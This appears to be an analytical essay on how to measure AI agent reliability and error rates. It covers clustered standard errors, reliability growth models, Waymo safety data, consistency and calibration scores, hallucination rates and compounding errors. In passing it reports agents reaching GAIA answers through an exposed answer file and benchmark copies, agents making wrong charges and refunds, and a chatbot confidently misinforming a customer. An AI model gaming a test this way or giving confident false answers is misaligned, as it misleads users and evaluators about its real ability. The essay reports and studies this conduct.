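These numbers apply only to the same 500 tasks. More runs average out the luck within each task, but not the luck in which tasks the benchmark contains. The score of the agent that averaged 34.4% varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The formula at the start of this section gives a total standard error of 2.1 points for one run, so the choice of tasks also contributes about 1.5 points. Ten runs reduce the total to 1.6 points, and more runs can't reduce it below 1.5. As evidence about similar tasks outside the benchmark, the 5,000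 attempts are about as informative as 900 independent ones.

Clustered standard errors correct for this. The analyst groups related trials into clusters, such as all attempts at one task or all questions about one text, and adds a term for the trials that share a cluster:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄))

Here s_i and s_j are the scores of two different trials in the same cluster, s̄ is the average score, and the sum counts every such pair in both orders. If trials in a cluster are independent, the products cancel out and the ordinary standard error remains. If they always succeed or fail together, each cluster counts as a single trial. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, where the ordinary formula gave 0.44. Because the error was three times larger, the questions provided about as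 much information as a ninth as many independent questions would.

Some agent benchmarks now use the method. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether agents break European law, has 600 requests, but they are variations on 60 originals, so it clusters by original. *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, averages three runs of each task and counts the task once. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) reports a standard error for reruns of its fixed tasks with its main score, and one clustered by task with its pass rates and costs. The first is enough for tracking results on one benchmark over time, but claims about other tasks need the second. The statistics are old, as *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, acknowledges, but there had been no convenient tool for applying them.

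Clustered standard errors also shrink to zero when there are no failures, so a cautious tester can apply the rule of three to the number of clusters instead. A perfect record on the 600 requests would bound the error rate below 0.5% if all the requests were independent, but only below 5% if each original counts once. A shortage of independent tasks is also one reason METR's confidence intervals for time horizons are so wide.

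### Reliability growth models

Testing every new version from scratch makes no use of the evidence from earlier ones. Engineers who test, repair and retest aircraft parts or weapons have the same problem, and they combine the results with reliability growth models. The oldest goes back to J. T. Duane, who in 1964 plotted the average time between failures against total test time on logarithmic axes and got roughly straight lines, as NIST's *Duane plots*, a page of the US standards institute's engineering handbook, recounts. A straight line there means that the cumulative number of failures N after t hours of testing follows

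N(t) = a × t^b

The failure rate at time t is then a × b × t^(b − 1). It stays constant if b is 1, falls if b is below 1 and rises if b is above 1. Larry Crow, working with the US Army analysis group AMSAA, later treated the failures as random events around this curve. According to ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*, this lets engineers test whether an apparent improvement is more than chance, which Duane's version does not allow.

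In NIST's example, a system fails eight times in 1,500 hours of testing and repair, at hours 33, 76, 145, 347, 555, 811, 1,212 and 1,499. The gaps between failures tend to get longer. To estimate b, NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* subtracts one from the number of failures and divides by the sum of ln(1,500/t) over the failure times t, which gives 7/12.42, or 0.563. The average time between failures over the whole test is 188 hours, but the estimate for the end of the test is 1,500/(8 × 0.563), or 333 hours. If repairs continued to work as well, the curve predicts about four more failures in the next 1,500 hours. Eight failures support only a rough estimate. In a similar NIST example with ten failures, the estimate is 310 hours, and even an 80% confidence interval runs from 158 to 549 hours.

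Unlike both hypotheses about AI error rates, the growth curve depends on accumulated testing rather than calendar time. With b at 0.563, the failure rate falls by 26% each time total testing doubles, and total testing has to grow almost fivefold to halve it. If testing continues at a constant pace, the failure rate falls more and more slowly over the years, which looks like a plateau even though the curve has no floor above zero. If testing and use grow exponentially, the same curve produces steady improvement.

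An error floor is easy to add to a reliability model. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) describes a 1990 model by Bastani and Chen that combines two independent sources of failure, one with a falling rate and one with a fixed rate, which is the floor. The paper suggests that a model of this kind may suit AI better than the usual assumption that enough testing brings software close to perfection.

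Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose applying reliability growth models to AI by treating retraining as a repair and comparing failures before and after it. This works best for small changes to one system. Most of the assumptions fail when a new AI model replaces the last. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of US weapons testing, explains that growth models generally assume that only the design fixes change between tests. A new AI model may fail at things its predecessor did well, and it often runs in a new harness and gets harder work from its users.

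The formula also describes a failure rate that falls smoothly, but a model that nobody updates has a constant failure rate until the next model is released. ReliaSoft describes Crow-AMSAA as a tool for tracking reliability within a test phase, not across phases, and each release amounts to a new phase. Finally, the formula requires a value for t. Pan and colleagues point out that records of AI failures rarely include how many hours the system ran or how many tool calls it made, and a failure rate can't be calculated without that information.

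The National Research Council's panel rejected forecasts from growth models, even for hardware, unless the models had been thoroughly validated. It expected validation would usually show that the forecasts fail beyond the very near future. Growth models are more useful for describing how a system has improved so far.

### What self-driving cars show

Self-driving cars have produced far more data on rare failures than language models have. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock estimated how many miles these cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, showing that self-driving cars do no worse takes 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night. Measuring their death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, and showing that they are 20%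 safer than human drivers takes 11 billion. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing a 20% lower injury rate would take 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had logged about 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. It reports 94% (47) fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, which implies about three crashes instead of 50. With only three crashes, the reduction could plausibly be anything from 82% to 99%, even if the human benchmark is exactly right. For crashes with any injury, EVwire gives Waymo's figure as 82% (707) fewer, and this estimate is much more precise because it implies about 155 crashes, where human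 drivers would have had 860.

Kalra and Paddock's argument has held up for deaths. Even 220 million miles without a death would fall short of the 275 million they required. Detecting a 20% difference in death rates would take 11 billion miles, or more than fifty years at Waymo's pace of roughly four million miles a week. The difference in injuries was far larger than 20%, so it could be detected much sooner. Waymo also gathered this evidence after launch, while running a service.

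A record of no serious crashes in a single city can be weak evidence that a system is safer than human drivers. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over Waymo's mileage, and Waymo had none, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). An average human driver would have had a 30% chance of having none over the same distance. Waymo (2025) had earlier left Atlanta out of its comparisons because its cars had driven too few miles there.

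The totals also combine different software versions and places. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), notes that the RAND calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way it is used changes. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, so the figures don't apply to driving in general.

Telling whether the cars are getting safer is harder still. Pan and colleagues looked for a trend in an earlier and more frequent event, the disengagement, when a test car in California leaves autonomous mode. They fitted an exponential trend to disengagements per mile from December 2017 to November 2019, so steady improvement would mean the rate fell by the same percentage each month. The rate halved about every ten months at Cruise and every five at Pony AI, and stayed flat at Zoox. Waymo's rate fell by an estimated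 2% a month. But its 224 disengagements were more unevenly spread than independent events would be, and after Pan and colleagues widened the error bars to allow for this, the data were consistent with anything from a halving every 13 months to a slight worsening.

Waymo's crash reports also leave it unclear whether its cars have recently become safer. Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes than the human benchmark at about 170 million miles, and 94% fewer in its next update, at 220 million. Both percentages are consistent with a total of three serious crashes, so there may have been none in the latest 50 million miles. At the earlier rate, that would happen by chance about 40% of the time. The reduction in all injury crashes stayed at 82%. If the rate of injury crashes had halved over the latest 50 million miles, the cumulative reduction would have risen to about 84%, so a large recent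 improvement is unlikely unless harder routes or a change in the human benchmark hid it.

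## Whether models are consistent and know when they are wrong

An error rate shows how often a model fails, but not whether it would succeed on a second try or flag that its answer may be wrong. People who delegate work need to know both. Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistency and the ability to flag likely errors have barely improved while success rates climbed, so these qualities also matter to the dispute over steady improvement.

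### Pass@k and pass^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A model that succeeds on 90% of attempts will succeed on five in a row only 59% of the time, although it will practically always succeed at least once in five. To succeed on five in a row 90% of the time, it has to succeed on 97.9% of attempts.

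On a benchmark, p differs between tasks, so the analyst calculates pass^k for each task and averages the results. An agent with an average success rate of 90% can have a pass^5 anywhere between 59% and 90%. It gets 59% if it succeeds nine times in ten on every task, and 90% if it always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth. Its pass@5 would be almost 100% in the first case and 90% in the second. A wide gap between pass@k and pass^k is a sign that many of the results depend on chance. The gap is substantial for every model in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the public leaderboard for the study by Rabanser and colleagues.

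A steadily improving model can score poorly on pass^5 for years, so a low pass^k is not in itself evidence of a plateau. At an error rate of 10% per attempt, the chance of at least one failure in five attempts is 41%. It falls to 23% at an error rate of 5%, and to 4.9% at 1%. Once failures are rare, this chance is about five times the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly halves it.

### Twelve measures of reliability

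Rabanser and colleagues looked at how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and other safety-critical industries define reliability. They found four recurring concerns and turned them into twelve measures for agents, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Dimension | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeats of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Types of action | Whether repeats use the same mix of actions |
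| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether repeats take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | Whether repeats cost about the same time and money |
| Robustness | Faults | How much of the success rate survives simulated tool failures |
| Robustness | Environment | How much survives changes to data formats and tool interfaces |
| Robustness | Prompts | How much survives rewording of the instructions |
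| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | How close each confidence rating comes to the actual result |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm | How mild the violations are when the agent does break one |

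The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. It excludes safety because an average could hide rare but severe harm.

Rabanser and colleagues ran the 15 models, which came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and tau-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that call for searching the web, reading files and running code, and people typically get more than 90% of them right. The agents attempted each GAIA question and each of the 26 valid airline tasks from tau-bench five times. The researchers set output randomness to zero where the model allowed it, so the remaining variation in those models came from sources such as rounding differences and server load.

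In further runs, GPT-4o reworded each instruction in five ways, imitating the typos and abbreviations of real users. The testers also injected faults such as timeouts into a fifth of the tool calls and changed details such as date formats and field names. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

Most agents recovered from technical faults such as timeouts and garbled responses with little loss. Rewording the instructions hurt performance more, mainly on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may run a different web search. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run, but in different orders. The time and money they used varied widely, especially on GAIA, which makes them hard to budget for.

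### A consistency score that can fall as models improve

For a task with success rate p, the outcome consistency score is

(2p − 1)^2

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of success rates, but this one depends on them. As an agent's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, its score drops from 0.64 to 0, and it returns to 0.64 only when the success rate reaches 90%. An agent that succeeds half the time therefore scores lower than one that nearly always fails, even though almost any user would prefer the first.

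The leaderboard shows this pattern. Its weakest agent succeeds on only 16.7% of tasks, but its outcome consistency of 0.80 is the fifth best of the 15 because it fails so consistently. The four agents with success rates near 50% have consistency scores between 0.55 and 0.73, while the four most accurate agents, with success rates of 75% to 80%, have scores between 0.81 and 0.87.

Consistency scores are risky to compare across models of different sizes. Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. That may be true, but small models could also score well by failing every time, which is how Rabanser and colleagues explain why some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions.

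The preprint also had a mistake in the formula for the score, which gave zero to any task on which the five results were not all the same. The final version corrects this, and the general conclusion did not change. With only five runs, the corrected formula still gives scores that are slightly too high. A task that the agent solves exactly half the time scores 0.2 on average, when it should score 0.

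### Whether the same tasks keep failing

Systematic errors recur whenever the model repeats the task, while random errors appear on only some attempts. If an agent succeeded 80% of the time on every task, with independent attempts, running it five times and taking the majority answer would raise its success rate to 94%. If it always solved the same 80% of tasks, extra runs would not help, and only a better model or better tools could improve its performance on the rest.

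The leaderboard doesn't report how often a retry succeeds, but its scores are enough to estimate it. Let e be the error rate and C the outcome consistency. With five runs per task, the chance that a retry succeeds after a failure is about

0.3125 × (1 − C) / e

The most accurate agent has an error rate of 20% and a consistency of 0.85, which imply that retrying a failed task would succeed an estimated 23% of the time. If failures were random, a retry would succeed 80% of the time, so most of its failures are systematic. For the four most accurate agents, the estimated retry success rate ranges from 19% to 28%.

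Better agents should succeed more often on a retry, so a fair comparison divides each agent's success rate on retries by its ordinary success rate. This ratio would be 100% if failures were purely random and 0% if they were purely systematic. It is 25% to 36% for the four most accurate agents and 34% to 56% for the other eleven, so the best agents are less erratic for their level of success than most of the weaker ones. This is evidence against the claim that consistency has hardly improved, but the estimate is rough because the leaderboard averages two quite different benchmarks.

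Some systematic failures are caused by wrong answer keys or faults in the harness rather than by the model. While checking their software, Rabanser and colleagues found that their agents had failed every GAIA task involving an Excel spreadsheet because a software component was missing. They fixed the problem before the final version.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent that sometimes fails is much easier to use if it warns users when it may be wrong. Air Canada had to pay damages after its chatbot wrongly told a customer, with no sign of doubt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. A useful warning requires both calibration and discrimination.

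To measure calibration, Rabanser and colleagues group tasks by the agent's stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate. They average the gaps, weighted by the number of tasks in each group, and subtract the result from 1. To measure discrimination, they pair every success with every failure and calculate the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. Random confidence ratings would score 0.5.

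An agent can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to spot its failures. If it succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence, its confidence matches its success rate, but a user can't tell which tasks to check. An agent with good discrimination, meaning it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, is more helpful even if it is poorly calibrated, because the user can accept the half of its work it is most confident about and review the rest.

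Calibration improved clearly over the 24 months, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA. Discrimination improved on tau-bench, but it stagnated on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The tau-bench gain is also uncertain. Rabanser and colleagues tested whether success rates rise when an agent drops the tasks it is least confident about. On tau-bench, most models did no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The agent with the highest success rate on the leaderboard has a discrimination score of only 0.54.

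The Brier score combines the two qualities. For each task, the tester takes the gap between the agent's confidence, from 0 to 1, and the result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The score is 1 minus the average squared gap. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence every time gets 0.84. The leaderboard's most accurate agent also succeeds on 80% of tasks, but it gets 0.81. The six agents with the highest overall reliability all score within 0.04 of what they would get by always reporting their average success rate, three slightly above and three slightly below. Their confidence roughly matches how often they succeed overall, but it gives little indication of which tasks they will succeed on.

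A rising Brier score can also come from accuracy alone. An agent that always reports 90% confidence would score 0.32 at a success rate of 16.7% and 0.83 at 80%. The actual scores on the leaderboard go from 0.43 for the weakest agent to 0.81 for the most accurate. Newer models may therefore be more predictable mainly because they fail less often, rather than because they recognize their failures. Calibration can improve the same way, because an overconfident agent becomes better calibrated as its success rate rises toward its stated confidence.

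### Testing the case for a plateau

The phrase "industry-wide plateau" in Rabanser and colleagues' caption depends on four claims: success rates rose quickly over 24 months, overall reliability hardly rose, the overall score is a fair measure of reliability, and the pattern holds across the industry. A plateau also requires the gains to be shrinking toward zero.

The rise in success rates is well established. One reason to doubt it was that the GAIA agents could reach the official answers in several ways. A file in a folder they could open contained the answers, and some agents went straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues closed these routes for the final version. According to Princeton, all the models added since January 2026 still made a noticeable jump in accuracy.

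How far reliability lags behind success rate depends on the scale. The agent with the lowest overall reliability scores 0.69 and has a success rate of 16.7%, while the agent with the highest scores 0.87 and has a success rate of 74.6%. The difference in reliability looks small beside the difference in success. Measured as distance from perfection, though, the second agent's reliability shortfall is 58% smaller (0.13 rather than 0.31) and its error rate is 70% lower, so reliability lags only moderately. These two agents are the extremes of a ranking, not measurements from two dates, so comparing them doesn't show how fast reliability is improving. Across all 15 agents, success rate and overall reliability have a correlation of 0.92. More capable agents are therefore more reliable by this score, although each additional ten percentage points of success goes with an increase of only about 0.026.

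A slow rise is also different from a plateau. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan note in *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, that their linear trend would reach 100% reliability in three years. They don't expect the trend to stay linear, and it can't do so indefinitely, because a straight line would continue past 100%. They expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the last, as in Karpathy's march of nines, so reliability would improve steadily if developers kept up a constant effort.

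The weakest claim is that the overall score is a fair measure. A third of it is robustness, which compares an agent's success rate under disturbance only with its own normal rate. Even the weakest agent scores 0.92 on this, because an agent that rarely succeeds has few successes to lose. This third of the score started near its maximum and could hardly rise. Another third is consistency, whose outcome component falls as agents pass through middling success rates. The overall score would therefore rise slowly even if agents were becoming more dependable at a good pace.

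The score also omits safety, the dimension with the largest gains. The weakest agent broke a rule in 33% of tasks, compared with about 1% for the best. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. Rabanser and colleagues had a sensible reason for reporting safety separately, but a headline about reliability as a whole should mention that violations became much rarer. A language model judged the violations, which adds some uncertainty.

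Rabanser and colleagues tested models from three companies, and the models of all three cluster together. Reliability rose moderately on one benchmark, tau-bench, but barely on the other, GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The GAIA result is the study's best evidence for a plateau. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behavior is easier on structured tasks with a fixed set of tools than in open-ended work on the web. If they are right, reliability could be stalling in some kinds of work while it improves in others.

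The study by Rabanser and colleagues shows a lag, but its two benchmarks are not enough to tell a stall from slow progress. At a success rate of 80%, the standard error is almost 8 points on the benchmark with 26 tasks and 3 points on GAIA, which has 165. The study also used only one harness for each benchmark, and the researchers expect that others could give quite different results. Setting randomness to zero may have made the agents look better than they would in practice, because developers often need some randomness to get the highest success rate. Distinguishing a stall from slow progress would take several more generations of models on the same open-ended tasks.

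### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

One objection to measuring reliability separately is that developers could instead raise success rates until failures disappear. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that never failed would be reliable, just as a perfectly accurate classifier would be perfectly fair.

But they give two reasons why perfection will remain out of reach. The weaker one is that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve, so success rates on the latest tests will stay well below 100%. New benchmarks don't make a company's refund requests harder, and the error rate on a fixed set of tasks can keep falling. The argument is stronger where users give agents harder work as the agents improve.

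The other reason is that error rates would have to fall very low. In the blog post, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that high-stakes autonomous work needs success rates between 99.9% and 99.999% before it stops mattering whether failures are predictable, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track for this. Going from an error rate of 20% to 0.1% takes 7.6 halvings, and reaching 0.001% takes 14.3. That would take roughly 8 to 14 years if errors halve every year, or 4 to 7 if they halve every six months. So the objection is not absurd, but it depends on error rates continuing to halve far below the levels anyone has measured on agent benchmarks.

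Consistency affects how much checking an agent needs, but Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always desirable. A brainstorming assistant that produced the same ideas every time would not be very useful.

### Why models guess

A model that doesn't know the answer to a factual question can say so or make one up. A confident false answer is usually called a hallucination. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) adopt an explanation Kalai and colleagues gave earlier that year, that models hallucinate because most benchmarks reward guessing.

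Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability p of being right, it earns p points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none, so guessing raises the expected score whenever p is above zero. On 1,000 questions where a model has a one-in-five chance of being right, guessing every time adds about 200 points to its score and produces about 800 false answers. A model that answers "I don't know" every time scores zero on the same questions. Developers who train and select models for high scores will therefore tend to end up with models that guess.

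The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs c points, a guess earns on average

p − c × (1 − p)

which is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of half a point, guessing pays when the model is more than 33% sure. With a penalty of one point, the threshold is 50%, and with nine points it is 90%. By choosing c, a benchmark's makers decide how sure a model should be before it answers.

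If this explanation is right, how often models guess depends on what developers reward. Developers should then be able to reduce guessing without building a larger model, so today's hallucination rates aren't necessarily a floor. But it doesn't follow that a model can tell which of its answers are guesses. If it can't, penalizing wrong answers could only make it answer fewer questions, including ones it would have gotten right.

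### What a hallucination rate counts

AA-Omniscience tests what a model knows and whether it guesses when it doesn't know. A program based on GPT-5 wrote the first version's 6,000 questions from authoritative sources, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Guessing goes against the test's instructions, which tell the model to say so if it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer.

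Another model sorts the answers into four classes. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, and the reference answer is 24.8. An answer of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct because it lacks the requested detail, 28.0 is incorrect, and an answer that admits uncertainty counts as not attempted. The hallucination rate is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

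The hallucination rate covers only the questions the model did not answer correctly. A rate of 59% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of those questions, not that 59% of all its answers are false. Multiplying the hallucination rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives wrong answers as a share of all questions.

The current version has 3,000 private questions, which each model answers once without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The rates for the two Google models and Claude Opus 5.5 come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The table also includes two leading models from the first version of the test.

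| Model | Tested | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025 | 36% | 49% | 31% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | Nov 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Oct 2026 | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Oct 2026 | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Oct 2026 | 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
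| GPT-6.2 Astra | Nov 2026 | 65% or more | 59% | 21% or less | 24% or less |

The last two columns are calculated, and the final one ignores partially correct answers. The 65% for Claude Opus 5.5 and the 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus follow from their scores on the benchmark's index, which is the percentage of correct answers minus that of incorrect ones. GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, so its share of correct answers must be at least that of Opus 5.5.

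The hallucination rate is a misleading measure of progress at Anthropic because it was about 50% in both years, while wrong answers fell from 31% of all questions to 17%. They fell because the newer model can answer far more questions correctly, so it has fewer occasions to guess. At OpenAI, wrong answers fell from 49% to 21% or less. More correct answers alone would have lowered that share to about 28% if the hallucination rate had stayed at 81%, so a reduced tendency to guess accounted for the smaller part of the drop. Both comparisons are approximate because the test was revised between the two years.

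Artificial Analysis (2026) made that revision in October by removing saturated and public questions, adding new ones and correcting ambiguous or faulty ones. Models scored on average 2 points lower on the new index. Gemini 4 Argon was an exception, and its hallucination rate fell from 15% in September to 4% on the revised test. Faulty questions are one possible reason, since they would make up a large share of the errors of a model that rarely answers unless it is sure. But GPT-6 Astra's rate should then have dropped somewhat too, and it only went from 51% to 50%. Whatever the cause, very low rates on this test can shift by ten points when the questions change.

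### What scale and training contribute

The gap between 4% and 59% is much too large to be chance, because with 3,000 questions the standard error of these rates is less than 2 points. Overall ability doesn't explain the gap either. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 59, 58 and 57 on Artificial Analysis's general index, but their hallucination rates were 11%, 50% and 50%.

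Jackson and colleagues examined the effect of size in models whose developers publish it. Larger models answered more questions correctly, but they did not consistently guess less when they lacked the answer. One Nvidia model with nine billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training, scored better on the benchmark's index than others of its size or larger. Scale thus seems to increase knowledge, while the tendency to guess depends mostly on how a developer trains the model after its initial training.

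Changes in the hallucination rate between successive models from the same company look more like adjustments to a setting than progress along a curve, so extrapolating the rate would make little sense. In September, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate of any leading model, at 4%, but its share of correct answers was 5 points lower than that of its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. That is what one would expect if Google had trained it to decline when unsure, since it would then make fewer lucky guesses. Carbon followed a month later with a share of correct answers 10 points higher and a hallucination rate of 11%. OpenAI's rate also rose, from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

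The evidence on training is indirect because it comes from test results rather than from the companies' training methods. Public scoring can't be the whole explanation either. In the October version of the Artificial Analysis index, correct answers on AA-Omniscience make up 10% of the total and a low hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Near Claude Opus 5.5's results, an extra guess raises the total only if it is at least 84% likely to be right. A model that gives wrong answers to half the questions it can't answer correctly is therefore losing points. Either Anthropic didn't train for this score, or the model can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones well enough to improve it.

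Argon's results show that a model can distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't, at least for short factual questions. It knew the answers to only about half the questions, but about 96% of the answers it gave were right. The agents in the Princeton study were far worse at making this distinction on GAIA, but their tasks were also different. A model either recalls a fact or doesn't, while an agent that has spent forty steps searching the web and editing files may have made a mistake at any step without leaving any sign of it.

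Someone who needs a task done may count "I don't know" as a failure, and by that measure Argon fails on 52% of the questions and GPT-6.2 Astra on 35% or less. Argon gives false answers less often, so it ranks higher if only those count as failures. Which model is more reliable depends on whether a false answer does more harm than no answer, and that differs between brainstorming and writing a prescription.

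A falling hallucination rate is poor evidence of steady improvement if the share of correct answers also falls. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and score 0 on the benchmark's index, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. A better way to track progress is to have models answer the same share of questions and compare how many of those answers are wrong. Carbon answers about 63% of the questions and gets 7% of those answers wrong. To compare Opus 5.5 with Carbon, a tester would have to drop Opus 5.5's least confident answers until answers to 63% of the questions remained, which requires a confidence rating for every answer.

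## How small errors add up over long tasks

Suppose a task has n steps, each step fails with probability e regardless of what happened before, and the agent can never repair a failure. Its chance of completing the task is

(1 − e)^n

An agent with a 1% error rate per step completes a 10-step task 90% of the time, a 69-step task half the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun (2024) used this formula to argue against language models in general in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If every token has some probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, a long enough answer is almost certain to be wrong. LeCun called such models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

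The algebra is correct, but Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the argument assumes e is the same at every step, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. LeCun stated the independence assumption on a slide he showed at New York University, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. He also called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

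As with pass^k, the formula is too pessimistic if errors cluster on a few tasks. At an average error rate of 1% per step, an agent completes 37% of 100-step tasks if its errors are independent, but 90% if they all fall on a tenth of the tasks.

The least realistic assumption is that errors are permanent. A model that reasons in writing can put down a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it, so the chance of being wrong can fall as the text gets longer, as *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects. Miranda proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a model that has two states, on track and off track. If the agent leaves the track with probability e at each step and returns with probability r, its chance of being on track after many steps settles at

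r / (r + e)

With e at 1% and r at 20%, this is 95%, however long the task.

Some errors really are permanent, though, such as a payment to the wrong account. If an agent eventually repairs a share q of its errors, its chance of success is about

(1 − e × (1 − q))^n

Success still decays exponentially, only more slowly. Repairing half of all errors doubles the length of task the agent can complete, and repairing 90% makes it ten times as long. LeCun's argument therefore shows that long outputs require a very low rate of unrepaired errors, e × (1 − q), not that they must fail. If that rate were 0.1% per token, a 10,000-token solution would be correct about once in 22,000 attempts, yet models now solve research-level mathematics problems with long chains of written reasoning.

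### The half-life model

A hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate for every minute that a human would need for the task. Success then decays with task length the way a radioactive substance decays with time. If T50 is the 50% time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

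S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

To find the time horizon T_p for another success rate p, set S(T_p) equal to p and take logarithms:

ln(p) = (T_p / T50) × ln(0.5)

T_p = T50 × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The last column of the table assumes that time horizons double every 3.6 months, the pace that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026.

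| Success rate | Time horizon as a share of T50 | Time horizon if T50 is 10 hours | Months to go from 50% to this rate on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 hours | 0 |
| 80% | 1/3.1 | 3.2 hours | 6 |
| 90% | 1/6.6 | 1.5 hours | 10 |
| 99% | 1/69 | 8.7 minutes | 22 |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 52 seconds | 34 |

Beyond a 99% success rate, each additional nine of reliability divides the time horizon by ten, and regaining the original horizon takes about a year. At the seven-month doubling time that Ord used in 2025, it would have taken almost two years.

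In this model, exponential growth in time horizons is equivalent to steady improvement in reliability. If T50 is the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, the error rate on a much shorter task of length t is about 0.69 × t/T50, so it halves each time T50 doubles.

Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six models and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own curve, which has two adjustable parameters instead of one. He did not test this formally, and the half-life model already failed to match some published results. It predicts that 80% horizons should be 3.1 times shorter than 50% horizons, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced these time horizons, found them four to six times shorter.

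The constant-hazard model fits humans badly. In the same data, people completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, they would have completed only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which doesn't follow from his formula.) People may be better at repairing their mistakes, or the data may mix people of different ability.

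### Whether the hazard changes during a task

The Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying lifetimes, adds one parameter, k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

If k is 1, this is the half-life model. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the beginning is less likely to fail later. If k is above 1, the hazard rises.

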